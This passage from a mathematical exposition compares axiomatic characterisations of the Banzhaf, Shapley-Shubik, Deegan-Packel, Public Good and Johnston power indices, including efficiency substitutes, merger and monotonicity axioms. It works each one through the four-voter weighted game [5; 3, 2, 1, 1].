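Unlike the Deegan-Packel and Public Good indices, which satisfy efficiency but not transfer, the Banzhaf index satisfies transfer, symmetry and the null player property. It is not efficient, since its values in [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] sum to 5/4 rather than 1. A set of axioms for it that parallels Dubey's therefore needs another axiom in place of efficiency.

### An axiom for the total

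Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, supplied the most direct replacement. The voters' numbers must sum to the total number of swings in the game, divided by $2^{n-1}$:

$$\sum_{i \in N} f_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{i \in N} |\eta_i(v)|.$$

The four voters in the example have 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 10 swings, so their index values must sum to 10/8 = 5/4.

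The derivation is the same as for Shapley-Shubik except in the unanimity games. If $S$ has $s$ members, each of them has $2^{n-s}$ swings in $u_S$, because the other members of $S$ must be present while each outsider may be present or absent. The players' values must therefore sum to $s \cdot 2^{n-s}/2^{n-1} = s/2^{s-1}$. Outsiders are null players and get 0, so by symmetry the members share the total equally and get $1/2^{s-1}$ each. The transfer axiom then extends the index from unanimity games to all simple games.

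| Game | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_{\{1,2\}}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| plus $u_{\{1,3,4\}}$ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| minus $u_{\{1,2,3,4\}}$ | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| equals [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/4 |

With anonymity in place of symmetry, the new axiom, like efficiency, needs to hold only in the games where any coalition with more than $s$ members wins. If $p_s$ is again the weight of a swing with $s$ members, the axiom requires

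$$n\binom{n-1}{s}\,p_s = \frac{n\binom{n-1}{s}}{2^{n-1}},$$

so every weight is $1/2^{n-1}$.

The parallel also holds beyond simple games. Vincent Feltkamp's *Alternative axiomatic characterizations of the Shapley and Banzhaf values* extends both Dubey's theorem and Dubey and Shapley's theorem to all cooperative games.

### Does the axiom assume its conclusion?

One can state efficiency without knowing the Shapley-Shubik index. The axiom for the total, however, uses the same calculation as the Banzhaf index itself, counting swings and dividing by $2^{n-1}$, so it doesn't explain why swings are the right thing to count.

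The same method works for any other index that adds up weighted swings. Suppose we count one point for each swing with exactly two members and ignore all other swings. In the four-voter game, the voters' numbers are then (3, 2, 1, 1), which sum to 7. The new index is the only one that satisfies transfer, symmetry, the null player property and the requirement that the voters' numbers in every game sum to the total number of two-member swings. The proof is the one above with different totals in the unanimity games. Since anyone can produce such a characterisation for an arbitrary index of this kind, having one is little reason to favour any of them.

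If every voter decides by tossing a fair coin, the total is the expected number of voters whose votes settle the outcome. It measures how sensitive the rule is to individual votes, and in the four-voter game it is 5/4. But someone who accepts the coin-tossing assumption can calculate each voter's chance of settling the outcome directly, without the axioms.

Nowak (1997), in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, notes that many authors have looked for a substitute for efficiency that would uniquely determine the Banzhaf value. The more successful substitutes do not refer to the sum of all players' values.

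### When a winning coalition loses its status

In *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*, Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano characterise both indices on the class of superadditive simple games, in which two coalitions with no member in common cannot both win. The two characterisations differ in only one axiom. Laruelle and Valenciano keep only anonymity from the earlier characterisations and restate the other conditions in terms of collective decisions.

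That axiom concerns a minimal winning coalition $S$ that becomes losing while all other coalitions keep their status. The members of $S$ lose power and the outsiders gain power. For the Shapley-Shubik index, the members' total loss equals the outsiders' total gain, which Haimanko calls total gain-loss balance. For the Banzhaf index, the members' average loss equals the outsiders' average gain.

In the four-voter game, let {1, 3, 4} become losing. What remains is $u_{\{1,2\}}$, so voters 1 and 2 now decide together.

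| Change in power | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | −1/12 | +1/4 | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | −1/8 | +1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/4 |

Each axiom determines how the weight of a swing depends on its size. When $S$ becomes losing, each member loses one swing, with weight $p_{s-1}$, and each outsider gains one, with weight $p_s$. The two conditions are therefore

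$$s\,p_{s-1} = (n-s)\,p_s \quad \text{(totals)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{s-1} = p_s \quad \text{(averages)}.$$

Equal totals give weights proportional to $1/\binom{n-1}{s}$, as in the Shapley-Shubik formula, while equal averages make all the weights the same, as in the Banzhaf formula.

Multiplying all numbers by a constant or adding the same constant to each affects neither condition. Laruelle and Valenciano therefore first characterise the indices up to a choice of zero and unit, and then fix these with separate normalising axioms. For instance, giving 0 to null players and 1 to dictators would be enough.

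In the Shapley-Shubik characterisation, this axiom is not very far from efficiency. Einy and Haimanko point out that it makes total power the same in every game, which is efficiency up to a change of scale. This is because removing minimal winning coalitions one at a time turns any game into the unanimity game of the whole committee, and each removal leaves total power unchanged.

On the Banzhaf side the gain is real, because the total that Dubey and Shapley had to postulate now comes out as a result. When a coalition with $s$ members stops winning, $s$ voters lose $1/2^{n-1}$ each and $n-s$ voters gain the same amount. Total power therefore falls by $(2s-n)/2^{n-1}$. Working back from the unanimity game of the whole committee gives

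$$\sum_{i \in N} B_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \text{ winning}} (2|S| - n).$$

The five winning coalitions in the example have 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 members and contribute 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 10, which again gives a total of 10/8. A winning coalition raises the total if it contains more than half the players and lowers it if it contains fewer than half, so the total is largest under simple majority rule.

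The axiom also reduces the disagreement to one situation. Suppose that voters 1, 3 and 4 vote yes and voter 2 votes no. Before the change, the proposal passes, and any of the three could have defeated it by switching sides. After the change, it fails, and voter 2 could have passed it by switching. Voters 1, 3 and 4 therefore each lose one position in which their vote is decisive, and voter 2 gains one. If all such positions count equally, the four changes in power must be the same size, but if the voters are dividing a fixed prize, voter 2 must gain the total that the other three lose. Someone with no opinion on whether the total power should be 5/4 may well have an opinion on which of these requirements is right.

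### Two voters merge

*An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer 1988) replaced the axiom that fixes the index's total with a condition on mergers, in which two voters become one who brings both votes to any coalition. In a weighted majority game their weights add up, so merging voters 2 and 3 turns [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] into [5; 3, 3, 1]. Later papers mostly use the condition in a form called 2-efficiency, which requires the merged voter's index to equal the sum of the two original voters' indices.

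The Banzhaf index satisfies 2-efficiency. Take any coalition $K$ without $i$ and $j$, and add up the changes in outcome that $i$ and $j$ make by joining $K$ or by joining $K$ after the other:

$$[v(K \cup i) - v(K)] + [v(K \cup ij) - v(K \cup j)] + [v(K \cup j) - v(K)] + [v(K \cup ij) - v(K \cup i)].$$

The terms with only one of the two voters cancel, which leaves $2[v(K \cup ij) - v(K)]$. The merged committee has one fewer voter, so its denominator is $2^{n-2}$ instead of $2^{n-1}$, which accounts for the factor 2. With the Shapley-Shubik weights, the terms don't generally cancel.

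| Merger | Minimal winning coalitions afterwards | Joint Banzhaf index, before and after | Joint Shapley-Shubik index, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | {12} | 1, 1 | 5/6, 1 |
| 1 and 3 | {13, 2}, {13, 4} | 3/4, 3/4 | 2/3, 2/3 |
| 2 and 3 | {1, 23} | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/2 |

A merger can also reduce voters' combined power under the Shapley-Shubik index. If three voters must all agree, two of them have a combined power of 2/3 before they merge and 1/2 afterwards.

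The Banzhaf column determines the index. It gives $f_1 + f_2 = 1$, $f_1 + f_3 = 3/4$ and $f_2 + f_3 = 1/2$, and the only solution is $f_1 = 5/8$, $f_2 = 3/8$ and $f_3 = 1/8$. Merging voters 1 and 4 shows that $f_4 = 1/8$ too. The same argument works for every committee of three or more, so only committees of two need a separate one. If an index satisfies 2-efficiency and we know it for all smaller committees, we know the sum of any two voters' numbers, and these sums determine each number.

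In *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, Casajus (2010) found that the dummy axiom also determines these. His argument is easiest to follow when three voters must all agree. Let their numbers be $a$, $b$ and $c$.

1. Let voter 3 merge into voter 1. Voters 1 and 2 must now agree, and voter 1 has $a + c$.
2. Let voter 3 merge into voter 2 instead. The result is the same two-voter game, and voter 2 has $b + c$ in it.
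3. If voters 1 and 2 then merge too, a dictator is left, who gets 1 by the dummy axiom. Hence $(a + c) + (b + c) = 1$, or $a + b + 2c = 1$.
4. Starting with voter 1 or voter 2 in the place of voter 3 gives $2a + b + c = 1$ and $a + 2b + c = 1$. So $a = b = c = 1/4$, and each voter in the two-voter game has 1/2.

The same steps apply if any one of the three can pass a proposal alone, and the dummy axiom covers the two games with a dictator. The dummy axiom and 2-efficiency therefore characterise the Banzhaf index without symmetry or transfer. Casajus proves this for all cooperative games and for superadditive simple games, and the argument here covers all simple games. The two axioms are not sufficient on a wider class that includes games in which the whole committee loses, where a third axiom such as transfer is necessary.

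This result meant that earlier characterisations contained redundant axioms. Lehrer's theorem for simple games used transfer, the dummy axiom, symmetry and the condition that merging never makes two voters jointly worse off. Nowak used neither transfer nor additivity. He combined 2-efficiency with symmetry, the dummy axiom and marginality, which makes a player's value depend only on that player's own contributions to coalitions. Casajus showed that symmetry is redundant in Lehrer's set, and that both symmetry and marginality are redundant in Nowak's. He also withdrew his own claim, made in *Marginality, differential marginality, and the Banzhaf value* (2011), that a similar set contained no superfluous axiom.

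Transfer, symmetry and the dummy axiom characterise the Shapley-Shubik index when combined with efficiency, and the Banzhaf index when combined with 2-efficiency. But two of the three shared axioms are redundant in the Banzhaf characterisation, so the two indices share less of their justification than they appear to from the lists of axioms.

Merging is also closely related to Laruelle and Valenciano's axiom. Let $i$ be a member of a minimal winning coalition $S$ and $j$ an outsider. If $i$ and $j$ merge, no coalition can contain one without the other, so the merged game is the same whether $S$ wins or loses. By 2-efficiency, the sum of their numbers must be the same in both cases, so $j$ gains whatever $i$ loses when $S$ becomes losing. In the example, voter 3 loses 1/8 and voter 2 gains 1/8. Since this holds for every such pair, the average loss among members of $S$ equals the average gain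 among outsiders.

As a principle about voting blocs, 2-efficiency is oddly limited, because it preserves the joint power of any two voters who merge but not always that of three. Voters 2, 3 and 4 together have a Banzhaf index of 3/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 5/8. If all three merge, the new voter and voter 1 must agree, so each has 1/2. Joint power falls because merging voters 2 and 3 makes voter 4 a null player, whose index drops from 1/8 to 0 before it joins them. It is hard to think of a reason for preserving joint power when two voters merge that wouldn't apply equally when three do. Casajus contrasts 2-efficiency with the corresponding property of the Shapley value, which preserves the sum when all players merge into one.

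In *Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance*, Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014) characterise the Banzhaf value for cooperative games in general without using mergers. They use the dummy axiom and the condition that a player's value does not change when one coalition containing the player loses some worth and another containing the player gains the same amount. They explain the condition by supposing that a coalition's size does not affect whether it forms. In voting games, the Banzhaf index likewise ignores coalition size. It is the number of winning coalitions that include the voter minus the number that do not, divided by $2^{n-1}$. In the example, voter 2 belongs to four of the five winning coalitions, so voter 2's index is (4 − 1)/8 = 3/8.

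### Players whom every coalition needs

In *Null, Nullifying, and Necessary Agents*, Alonso-Meijide, Costa and García-Jurado (2019) locate the difference in the treatment of special players. A necessary player is one without whom every coalition is worth nothing. In a simple game, this is a veto player. A nullifying player makes every coalition they join worth nothing. No simple game has a nullifying player, because the coalition of all players would then lose.

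Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and colleagues (2024), in *Necessary players and values*, restate the theorem about necessary players. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both additive and give null players 0. Adding one of the following conditions for a necessary player $i$ singles out one of them:

$$f_i(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{s-1}} \quad \text{(Shapley)}, \qquad f_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \ni i} v(S) \quad \text{(Banzhaf)}.$$

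For the Banzhaf value, a necessary player gets the plain average worth of all the coalitions that contain the player. For the Shapley value, one first takes the average for each coalition size and then averages over the sizes. Voter 1 has a veto in the four-voter game and belongs to eight coalitions, of which five win, so the plain average is 5/8. Sorted by size, the proportions that win are 0 of 1, 1 of 3, 3 of 3 and 1 of 1, and their average is

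$$\tfrac14\left(0 + \tfrac13 + 1 + 1\right) = \tfrac7{12}.$$

On simple games, transfer can replace additivity. Every member of $S$ has a veto in $u_S$ and everyone else is a null player, so either condition determines the index in all unanimity games. Transfer then extends it to the other simple games. Symmetry and efficiency are again unnecessary.

The objection to the axiom for the total also applies to these conditions, though less strongly. Each condition is the formula for its index, applied only to veto players. A veto player's vote is decisive whenever the others' votes are enough to pass the proposal with the veto player's support. It's therefore reasonable to measure the player's influence by how often this happens. The only open question is how to weight coalitions of different sizes, which the axioms isolate but don't settle.

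Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues also show that the Banzhaf condition contradicts efficiency in any game with more than two players. When all $n$ voters must agree, each has a veto, and the condition fixes each voter's power at $1/2^{n-1}$. With four voters the total is 1/2, but efficiency requires it to be 1.

### The normalised index

The normalised Banzhaf index divides each voter's number of swings by the total for all voters. It satisfies the three shared axioms, but none of the sets above characterises it.

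The normalised Banzhaf index cannot satisfy transfer, because by Dubey's theorem it would then be the Shapley-Shubik index. Transfer fails because the divisor changes from game to game. It is 5/4 in the four-voter game and 1, 3/4 and 1/2 in the three unanimity games used to build that game under transfer, so values that added up correctly before the division no longer do so afterwards. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) notes that rescaling the Banzhaf index also loses additivity, and that the Shapley value is the only efficient member of the semivalues, a family that also includes the Banzhaf index. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) reports the same exchange of additivity for efficiency in a variant of the Shapley-Shubik index that accounts for how cohesive coalitions are.

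The normalised index also violates the other axioms for the Banzhaf index. When voters 2 and 3 merge, their joint share rises from 2/5 to 1/2. When {1, 3, 4} becomes losing, voters 3 and 4 lose 1/10 each, voter 2 gains 1/5 and voter 1 stays at 1/2. The total loss equals the total gain, as it must for any efficient index, but the average loss and the average gain differ. Voter 1's unchanged share is also misleading, because this voter has lost one of two ways of passing a proposal. The Shapley-Shubik index and the original Banzhaf index both fall for voter 1. The normalised index doesn't, because voter 1's number of swings and the total number of swings both fall by a fifth.

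van der Laan and van den Brink (1998), in *Axiomatizations of the normalized Banzhaf value and the Shapley value*, introduced new axioms to characterise the normalised version for cooperative games, and characterised the Shapley value by similar ones. On simple games there is also a direct way to bring the normalised index into line with Dubey's set. Let $t(v)$ be the total number of swings in $v$. Since the Banzhaf index satisfies transfer, the normalised index satisfies a weighted version of it:

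$$t(v \vee w)\,f(v \vee w) + t(v \wedge w)\,f(v \wedge w) = t(v)\,f(v) + t(w)\,f(w).$$

Every simple game has at least one swing, so the weights are positive and the usual induction on minimal winning coalitions works. Efficiency, symmetry, the null player property and weighted transfer therefore characterise the normalised index. Because this characterisation keeps efficiency and changes transfer, the normalised index belongs with the Deegan-Packel and Public Good indices, while the original Banzhaf index belongs with the indices whose axioms include transfer. However, the weights come from the formula for the Banzhaf index, as does Dubey and Shapley's total.

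In *Voting power: notes for a revision of the paradigm*, Laruelle and Valenciano complain that normalising spoiled a clean probabilistic idea, though they blame Banzhaf himself rather than one of his followers.

### Should a power index be efficient?

The case for efficiency is strongest when there is something to divide. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues consider apartment owners who share the cost of installing an elevator. A rule whose shares added up to 5/4 or 1/2 of the bill would be useless. But they also mention applications in which efficiency is not essential, such as games used to measure the relevance of genes.

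Winning coalitions have a prize to share in some voting bodies, but not all. Haimanko lists three cases in which there is no prize to share: the coalition may gain nothing tangible, it may gain a public good, or "winning" may be just a label for groups large enough to pass a proposal. In these cases, there is no fixed total that the voters' index values should add up to. A fixed total does no harm within a single committee, so the disagreement is about comparisons between voting rules.

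When a committee of four equal members moves from unanimity to a rule under which any three can pass a proposal, each member's Shapley-Shubik index stays at 1/4, but the Banzhaf index rises from 1/8 to 3/8. If everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, each member's chance of being on the winning side rises from 9/16 to 11/16. Einy and Haimanko's gain-loss axiom rules out a change in which every member gains, so as a claim about influence over outcomes it is false in this example.

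A defender of efficiency can reply that the example depends on the coins. Suppose instead that all members vote yes with the same probability $p$, and that $p$ itself is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Members then tend to agree, since a popular proposal is popular with everyone. The probability that exactly the members of a given coalition of size $s$, among the other $n-1$ voters, vote yes is

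$$\int_0^1 p^s (1-p)^{n-s-1}\,dp = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!},$$

which is the Shapley-Shubik weight of a swing. Under this assumption, the Shapley-Shubik index is a voter's chance of being decisive, and these chances sum to 1 in every simple game. In the committee of four, a member is decisive with probability 1/4 under either rule. Nobody has imposed efficiency here to make the numbers into shares.

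So a fixed total does not by itself disqualify an index as a measure of influence. According to Laruelle and Valenciano, Banzhaf's own objection to the Shapley-Shubik index was that the probabilities behind it are unnatural for voting. This objection is more precise than the one about totals, and harder to settle by axioms. Independent coin tosses make near-unanimous votes very rare in a large committee, whereas a common random $p$ makes every number of yes votes from 0 to $n$ equally likely. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the committee and can't be determined from its list of winning coalitions.

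## Monotonicity axioms as a second parallel set

A second family of characterisations does not use unions and intersections of games. Its distinguishing axiom compares the same voter in two games. If the voter's position is at least as good in the second game, the voter's index value must not be lower there. Some versions first multiply each value by a factor that depends on the game.

### Young's axiom and simple games

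Peyton Young proposed the first axiom of this kind in 1985, for cooperative games in general. Strong monotonicity requires $f_i(v) \le f_i(w)$ whenever player $i$ contributes at least as much to every coalition in $w$ as in $v$:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \le w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ without } i.$$

Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic value. The theorem does not assume additivity or the null player property, and the latter follows from the three axioms. Efficiency and symmetry give every player 0 in the game where all coalitions are worth 0. A null player in any other game also contributes nothing to any coalition, so strong monotonicity gives that player 0 too.

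*Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) gives a new proof that moves through a chain of games. In its example, every single-player coalition is worth zero, and the aim is to find player 2's value in the first game of this table.

| Game | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | All three | Interchangeable players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | None |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 and 2 |
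| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | All |

In the third game each player gets 1. Player 3 makes the same contributions in the second game as in the third, so player 3 gets 1 there too, which leaves 3/2 each for players 1 and 2. Player 2 makes the same contributions in the first game as in the second, so player 2 gets 3/2 in the first game as well.

The worth of the whole committee changes from 3 to 4 and back along this chain, which cannot happen in simple games, where the whole committee is always worth 1. Pintér shows that Young's theorem holds on several classes of games, including the monotone, convex, concave and additive games, but he does not list simple games. He warns that a characterisation can be valid on one class and fail on another.

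On simple games, a voter's contributions are swings, so strong monotonicity requires that if all of voter $i$'s swings in $v$ are also swings in $w$, voter $i$ has at least as much power in $w$. The Shapley-Shubik index satisfies this because it adds a positive weight for each swing. The index that gives every voter $1/n$ in every game also satisfies it, and is efficient and symmetric too, so Young's theorem is false on the class of simple games. Álvarez-Mozos, Alonso-Meijide and Fiestras-Janeiro (2017), in *On the Externality-free Shapley–Shubik Index*, state in a footnote that the theorem holds for simple games, and use it to derive upper and lower bounds on power in games where a coalition's success may depend on how the other voters group themselves. Equal division meets the conditions of their result but violates the bounds, because it gives a dictator $1/n$ when both bounds are 1.

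Adding the null player property rules out equal division but does not restore uniqueness. With three voters, the shared axioms do not determine the index in two kinds of game, those with minimal winning coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 3} and those with minimal winning coalitions {1} and {2, 3}. Strong monotonicity holds if voter 1 gets the same number $a$ in both, with $a$ anywhere from 1/2 to 1, and voters 2 and 3 split the rest equally. The Shapley-Shubik index has $a = 2/3$, the normalised Banzhaf index 3/5 and the Deegan-Packel index 1/2, so all three satisfy all four axioms.

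With four voters the Deegan-Packel index no longer satisfies strong monotonicity. When {1, 3, 4} becomes winning in $u_{\{1,2\}}$, voter 1 keeps every old swing and gains {3, 4}, yet voter 1's index falls from 1/2 to 5/12. Many other indices still satisfy strong monotonicity together with efficiency and the null player property. Up to renaming the voters, there are 28 simple games with four voters and 37 possible forms for a voter's set of swings. If a voter's index depends only on this form, efficiency imposes 28 equations on 37 unknowns and the null player property adds one more, which leaves at least eight free dimensions. Small departures from the Shapley-Shubik index within this family still satisfy strong monotonicity, because each additional swing raises the Shapley-Shubik index by at least 1/12.

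Álvarez Mozos (2011), in *Essays on Cooperative Games with Restricted Cooperation and Simple Games*, credits a similar characterisation of the Banzhaf value to Lorenzo-Freire and colleagues. It replaces efficiency in Young's set with the axiom that the players' values sum to the Banzhaf total. This characterisation fails on simple games for the same reason. In the two three-voter games above, the Banzhaf index is (3/4, 1/4, 1/4), but (1/2, 3/8, 3/8) has the same total and violates none of the axioms.

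### Scaling by the minimal winning coalitions

Lorenzo-Freire and colleagues adapted Young's idea to the Deegan-Packel index in 2007, and Alonso-Meijide, Holler and others adapted it to the Public Good index in 2008. Both versions judge a voter's position by minimal winning coalitions instead of swings. Let $m(v)$ again be the number of minimal winning coalitions and $\ell(v)$ the sum of their sizes. Whenever $M_i(v) \subseteq M_i(w)$, so that all of voter $i$'s minimal winning coalitions in $v$ are also minimal winning coalitions in $w$, the axioms require

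$$m(v)\,f_i(v) \le m(w)\,f_i(w) \quad \text{(DP-monotonicity)},$$

$$\ell(v)\,f_i(v) \le \ell(w)\,f_i(w) \quad \text{(PG-monotonicity)}.$$

If voter $i$ has the same minimal winning coalitions in both games, the inequality holds in both directions, so the scaled numbers must be equal. For example, voter 2's only minimal winning coalition is {1, 2} in both $u_{\{1,2\}}$ and [5; 3, 2, 1, 1].

| Index and factor | Voter 2 in $u_{\{1,2\}}$ | Voter 2 in [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] |
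|---|---|---|
| Deegan-Packel × $m$ | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 |
| Public Good × $\ell$ | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 1/5 × 5 = 1 |
| Deegan-Packel × $\ell$ | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 1/4 × 5 = 5/4 |
| Public Good × $m$ | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/5 × 2 = 2/5 |

Each index satisfies its own axiom here and violates the other one. The Shapley-Shubik index passes the DP test for voter 2, since its value is also 1/4, but not for voter 3, who belongs only to {1, 3, 4}. The scaled values for voter 3 are 1/3 in $u_{\{1,3,4\}}$ and 2 × 1/12 = 1/6 in the four-voter game.

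The two indices satisfy their axioms in general because the factor cancels the division in the formula, as in the proofs for mergeability. This leaves either the sum of voter $i$'s shares or the number of $i$'s minimal winning coalitions, and neither can fall when $i$'s list grows.

The index itself can fall, however, as the Deegan-Packel index does for voter 1 when {1, 3, 4} joins {1, 2} on the list. Voter 1's Public Good index also falls, from 1/2 to 2/5. The scaled numbers nevertheless rise, from 1/2 to 5/6 and from 1 to 2. The name "monotonicity" therefore promises more than the axioms deliver. (They are also different from local monotonicity, which compares two voters in one game.)

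Some scaling is unavoidable. Suppose that the axiom uses a factor $K(v)$, and let $v$ be the game in which voter 1 or voter 2 can pass a proposal alone. Voter 1's only minimal winning coalition is {1}, as in the game where voter 1 is a dictator and must get 1. Hence $K(v)\,f_1(v) = K(u_{\{1\}})$, and likewise for voter 2. All other voters get 0, so efficiency implies

$$K(v) = K(u_{\{1\}}) + K(u_{\{2\}}).$$

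Both $m$ and $\ell$ pass this test, since each gives 2 = 1 + 1. An axiom without scaling has $K = 1$ everywhere and fails the test, so no index could satisfy that axiom together with efficiency and the null player property.

Judging a voter's position by minimal winning coalitions also differs from judging it by swings, although Álvarez Mozos presents the two conditions as equivalent. Voter 2 has the same minimal winning coalition in both games of the table, but {1, 3, 4} is a swing for voter 2 only in the first. Conversely, if three voters decide by majority and voter 1 then gains the right to act alone, voter 1 keeps both old swings and gains a third, but {1, 2} and {1, 3} are no longer minimal.

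### The uniqueness proof and its leftover voters

Alonso-Meijide and colleagues prove that each axiom, together with the three shared ones, uniquely determines its index. They again use induction on the number of minimal winning coalitions. If there is only one, the shared axioms determine the index. Now let $v$ have $r > 1$ minimal winning coalitions, and suppose that the axioms determine the index in all games with fewer.

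1. A voter who belongs to none of the minimal winning coalitions gets 0.
2. Suppose that voter $i$ belongs to some but not all. Delete the ones without $i$. The remaining game $v^i$ has fewer than $r$ minimal winning coalitions, and $i$ has the same ones as before. DP-monotonicity therefore gives $f_i(v) = m(v^i)\,f_i(v^i)/m(v)$, and PG-monotonicity gives the same equation with $\ell$ in place of $m$.
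3. A voter who belongs to all of them has a veto, and deleting coalitions gets us nowhere because there are none without this voter. But any two veto players are symmetric, since a coalition that lacks one of them loses whether or not the other joins. By efficiency, the veto players together get whatever the first two steps leave over, and by symmetry they share it equally.

In [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], we find the indices of voters 2, 3 and 4 first, and voter 1 gets the remainder. For the Deegan-Packel index, deleting {1, 3, 4} gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to voter 2, and deleting {1, 2} gives 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 to each of voters 3 and 4. This leaves 5/12 for voter 1. With PG-monotonicity, the same deletions give 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5 to voter 2 and 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5 to each of voters 3 and 4, which leaves 2/5 for voter 1.

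The proof uses monotonicity only to show that a voter's scaled index values are equal in two games where the voter has the same minimal winning coalitions. The axioms could therefore require only this equality and still single out the index. The inequality for improvements makes them easier to motivate.

The proof needs symmetry only for veto players, and every member of $S$ is a veto player in $u_S$. Soh Voutsa uses this in a version of the Deegan-Packel index in which coalitions of like-minded voters are more likely to form. Each minimal winning coalition has a weight that decreases with the average ideological distance between its members, and the scaling factor is the sum of the weights. Interchangeable voters may then get different numbers because their views differ, but veto players still get the same number, so the proof still works.

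On the class of weighted majority games, the second step can fail because deleting coalitions can produce a game outside the class. In [11; 7, 6, 4, 3, 1], voter 5 belongs to the minimal winning coalitions {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 5}. If only these two remain, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 5} lose. Each voter appears as many times in the two winning coalitions as in the two losing ones, so no weights and quota can produce this game. Replacing mergeability with monotonicity therefore avoids unions of games, but the difficulty that unions cause on this class remains.

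### How the monotonicity axioms relate to merging

The factors $m$ and $\ell$ are also the weights in the two mergeability axioms. Under DP-mergeability, $m(v)\,f_i(v)$ is the sum of $f_i$ over the unanimity games of all the minimal winning coalitions. By the null player property, coalitions without $i$ add nothing to this sum, so it depends only on the minimal winning coalitions that contain $i$, as DP-monotonicity requires. The same holds for the Public Good version, with each term multiplied by the coalition's size.

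The converse is false. The index that divides the square of a voter's number of minimal winning coalitions by $m(v)$ satisfies DP-monotonicity, symmetry and the null player property. In the four-voter game it gives voter 1 4/2 = 2, but it gives voter 1 a value of 1 in each of the two unanimity games, so DP-mergeability would require 1. Only efficiency excludes this index from the monotonicity characterisation. Mergeability assumes that the contributions of different coalitions add up. The monotonicity axioms assume only that other voters' coalitions don't matter after scaling, and efficiency is needed to derive that contributions add up. Someone who doubts the averaging rule may find the monotonicity axioms easier to accept, though they offer no new reason to scale by the number of coalitions instead of their total membership.

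The monotonicity sets also need one axiom fewer than they list, because the null player property follows from the others. Under either monotonicity axiom, voter $j$ has the same scaled number, say $k_j$, in every game where $j$ is a null player. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the scaled numbers of voters 1 and 2 when they are dictators. Efficiency in the two dictator games, and in the game where either of them can act alone, gives

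$$x_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} k_j = 1, \qquad x_2 + \sum_{j \neq 2} k_j = 1, \qquad x_1 + x_2 + \sum_{j \geq 3} k_j = 2.$$

Subtracting the third equation from the sum of the first two leaves $k_1 + \dots + k_n = 0$. With three or more voters, any two are null players when a third is a dictator, and are therefore symmetric. All the $k_j$ are therefore equal, so they are all 0.

With mergeability, by contrast, the null player property is indispensable, because equal division satisfies all the other axioms. Equal division violates the monotonicity axioms because a null player's value, $m(v)/n$ or $\ell(v)/n$, changes whenever the other voters' coalitions do. The two families of characterisations therefore share three axioms but do not rely on them equally.

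### Counting other winning coalitions

Like these two, three further indices divide each voter's score by a total, but they count more than the minimal winning coalitions. Multiplying each index by its own factor recovers the score. The results for voter 2, who has the same minimal winning coalition in both games, are as follows.

| Index | What the factor counts | Factor in [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] | Voter 2's score in $u_{\{1,2\}}$ | Voter 2's score in [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] |
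|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deegan-Packel | Minimal winning coalitions | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Public Good | Memberships in them | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Johnston | Winning coalitions with a critical member | 5 | 2 | 3/2 |
| Null-player-free, equal shares | Winning coalitions without null players | 5 | 1/2 | 17/12 |
| Null-player-free, memberships | Memberships in them | 15 | 1 | 4 |

The last three scores change even though voter 2's minimal winning coalitions stay the same, so axioms of the kind used so far cannot characterise these indices.

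For the Johnston index, Lorenzo-Freire and colleagues gave the first characterisation in 2007, with a transfer property that involves the index in certain unanimity games. Soh Voutsa models an axiom on theirs. If all coalitions have equal weight, it requires

$$f_i(v) = \frac{1}{|Q(v)|} \sum_{T \in Q(v)} f_i(u_{C(T)}),$$

where $Q(v)$ is again the set of winning coalitions with a critical member and $C(T)$ is the set of critical members of $T$. A voter is critical in $T$ exactly when every minimal winning coalition inside $T$ contains that voter, so $C(T)$ is the intersection of those minimal winning coalitions. In the four-voter game, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} have the critical members {1, 2}, the coalition {1, 3, 4} has all its members, and the whole committee has only voter 1. The axiom gives

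$$f(v) = \tfrac15\left(3 f(u_{\{1,2\}}) + f(u_{\{1,3,4\}}) + f(u_{\{1\}})\right) = \left(\tfrac{17}{30}, \tfrac{3}{10}, \tfrac1{15}, \tfrac1{15}\right).$$

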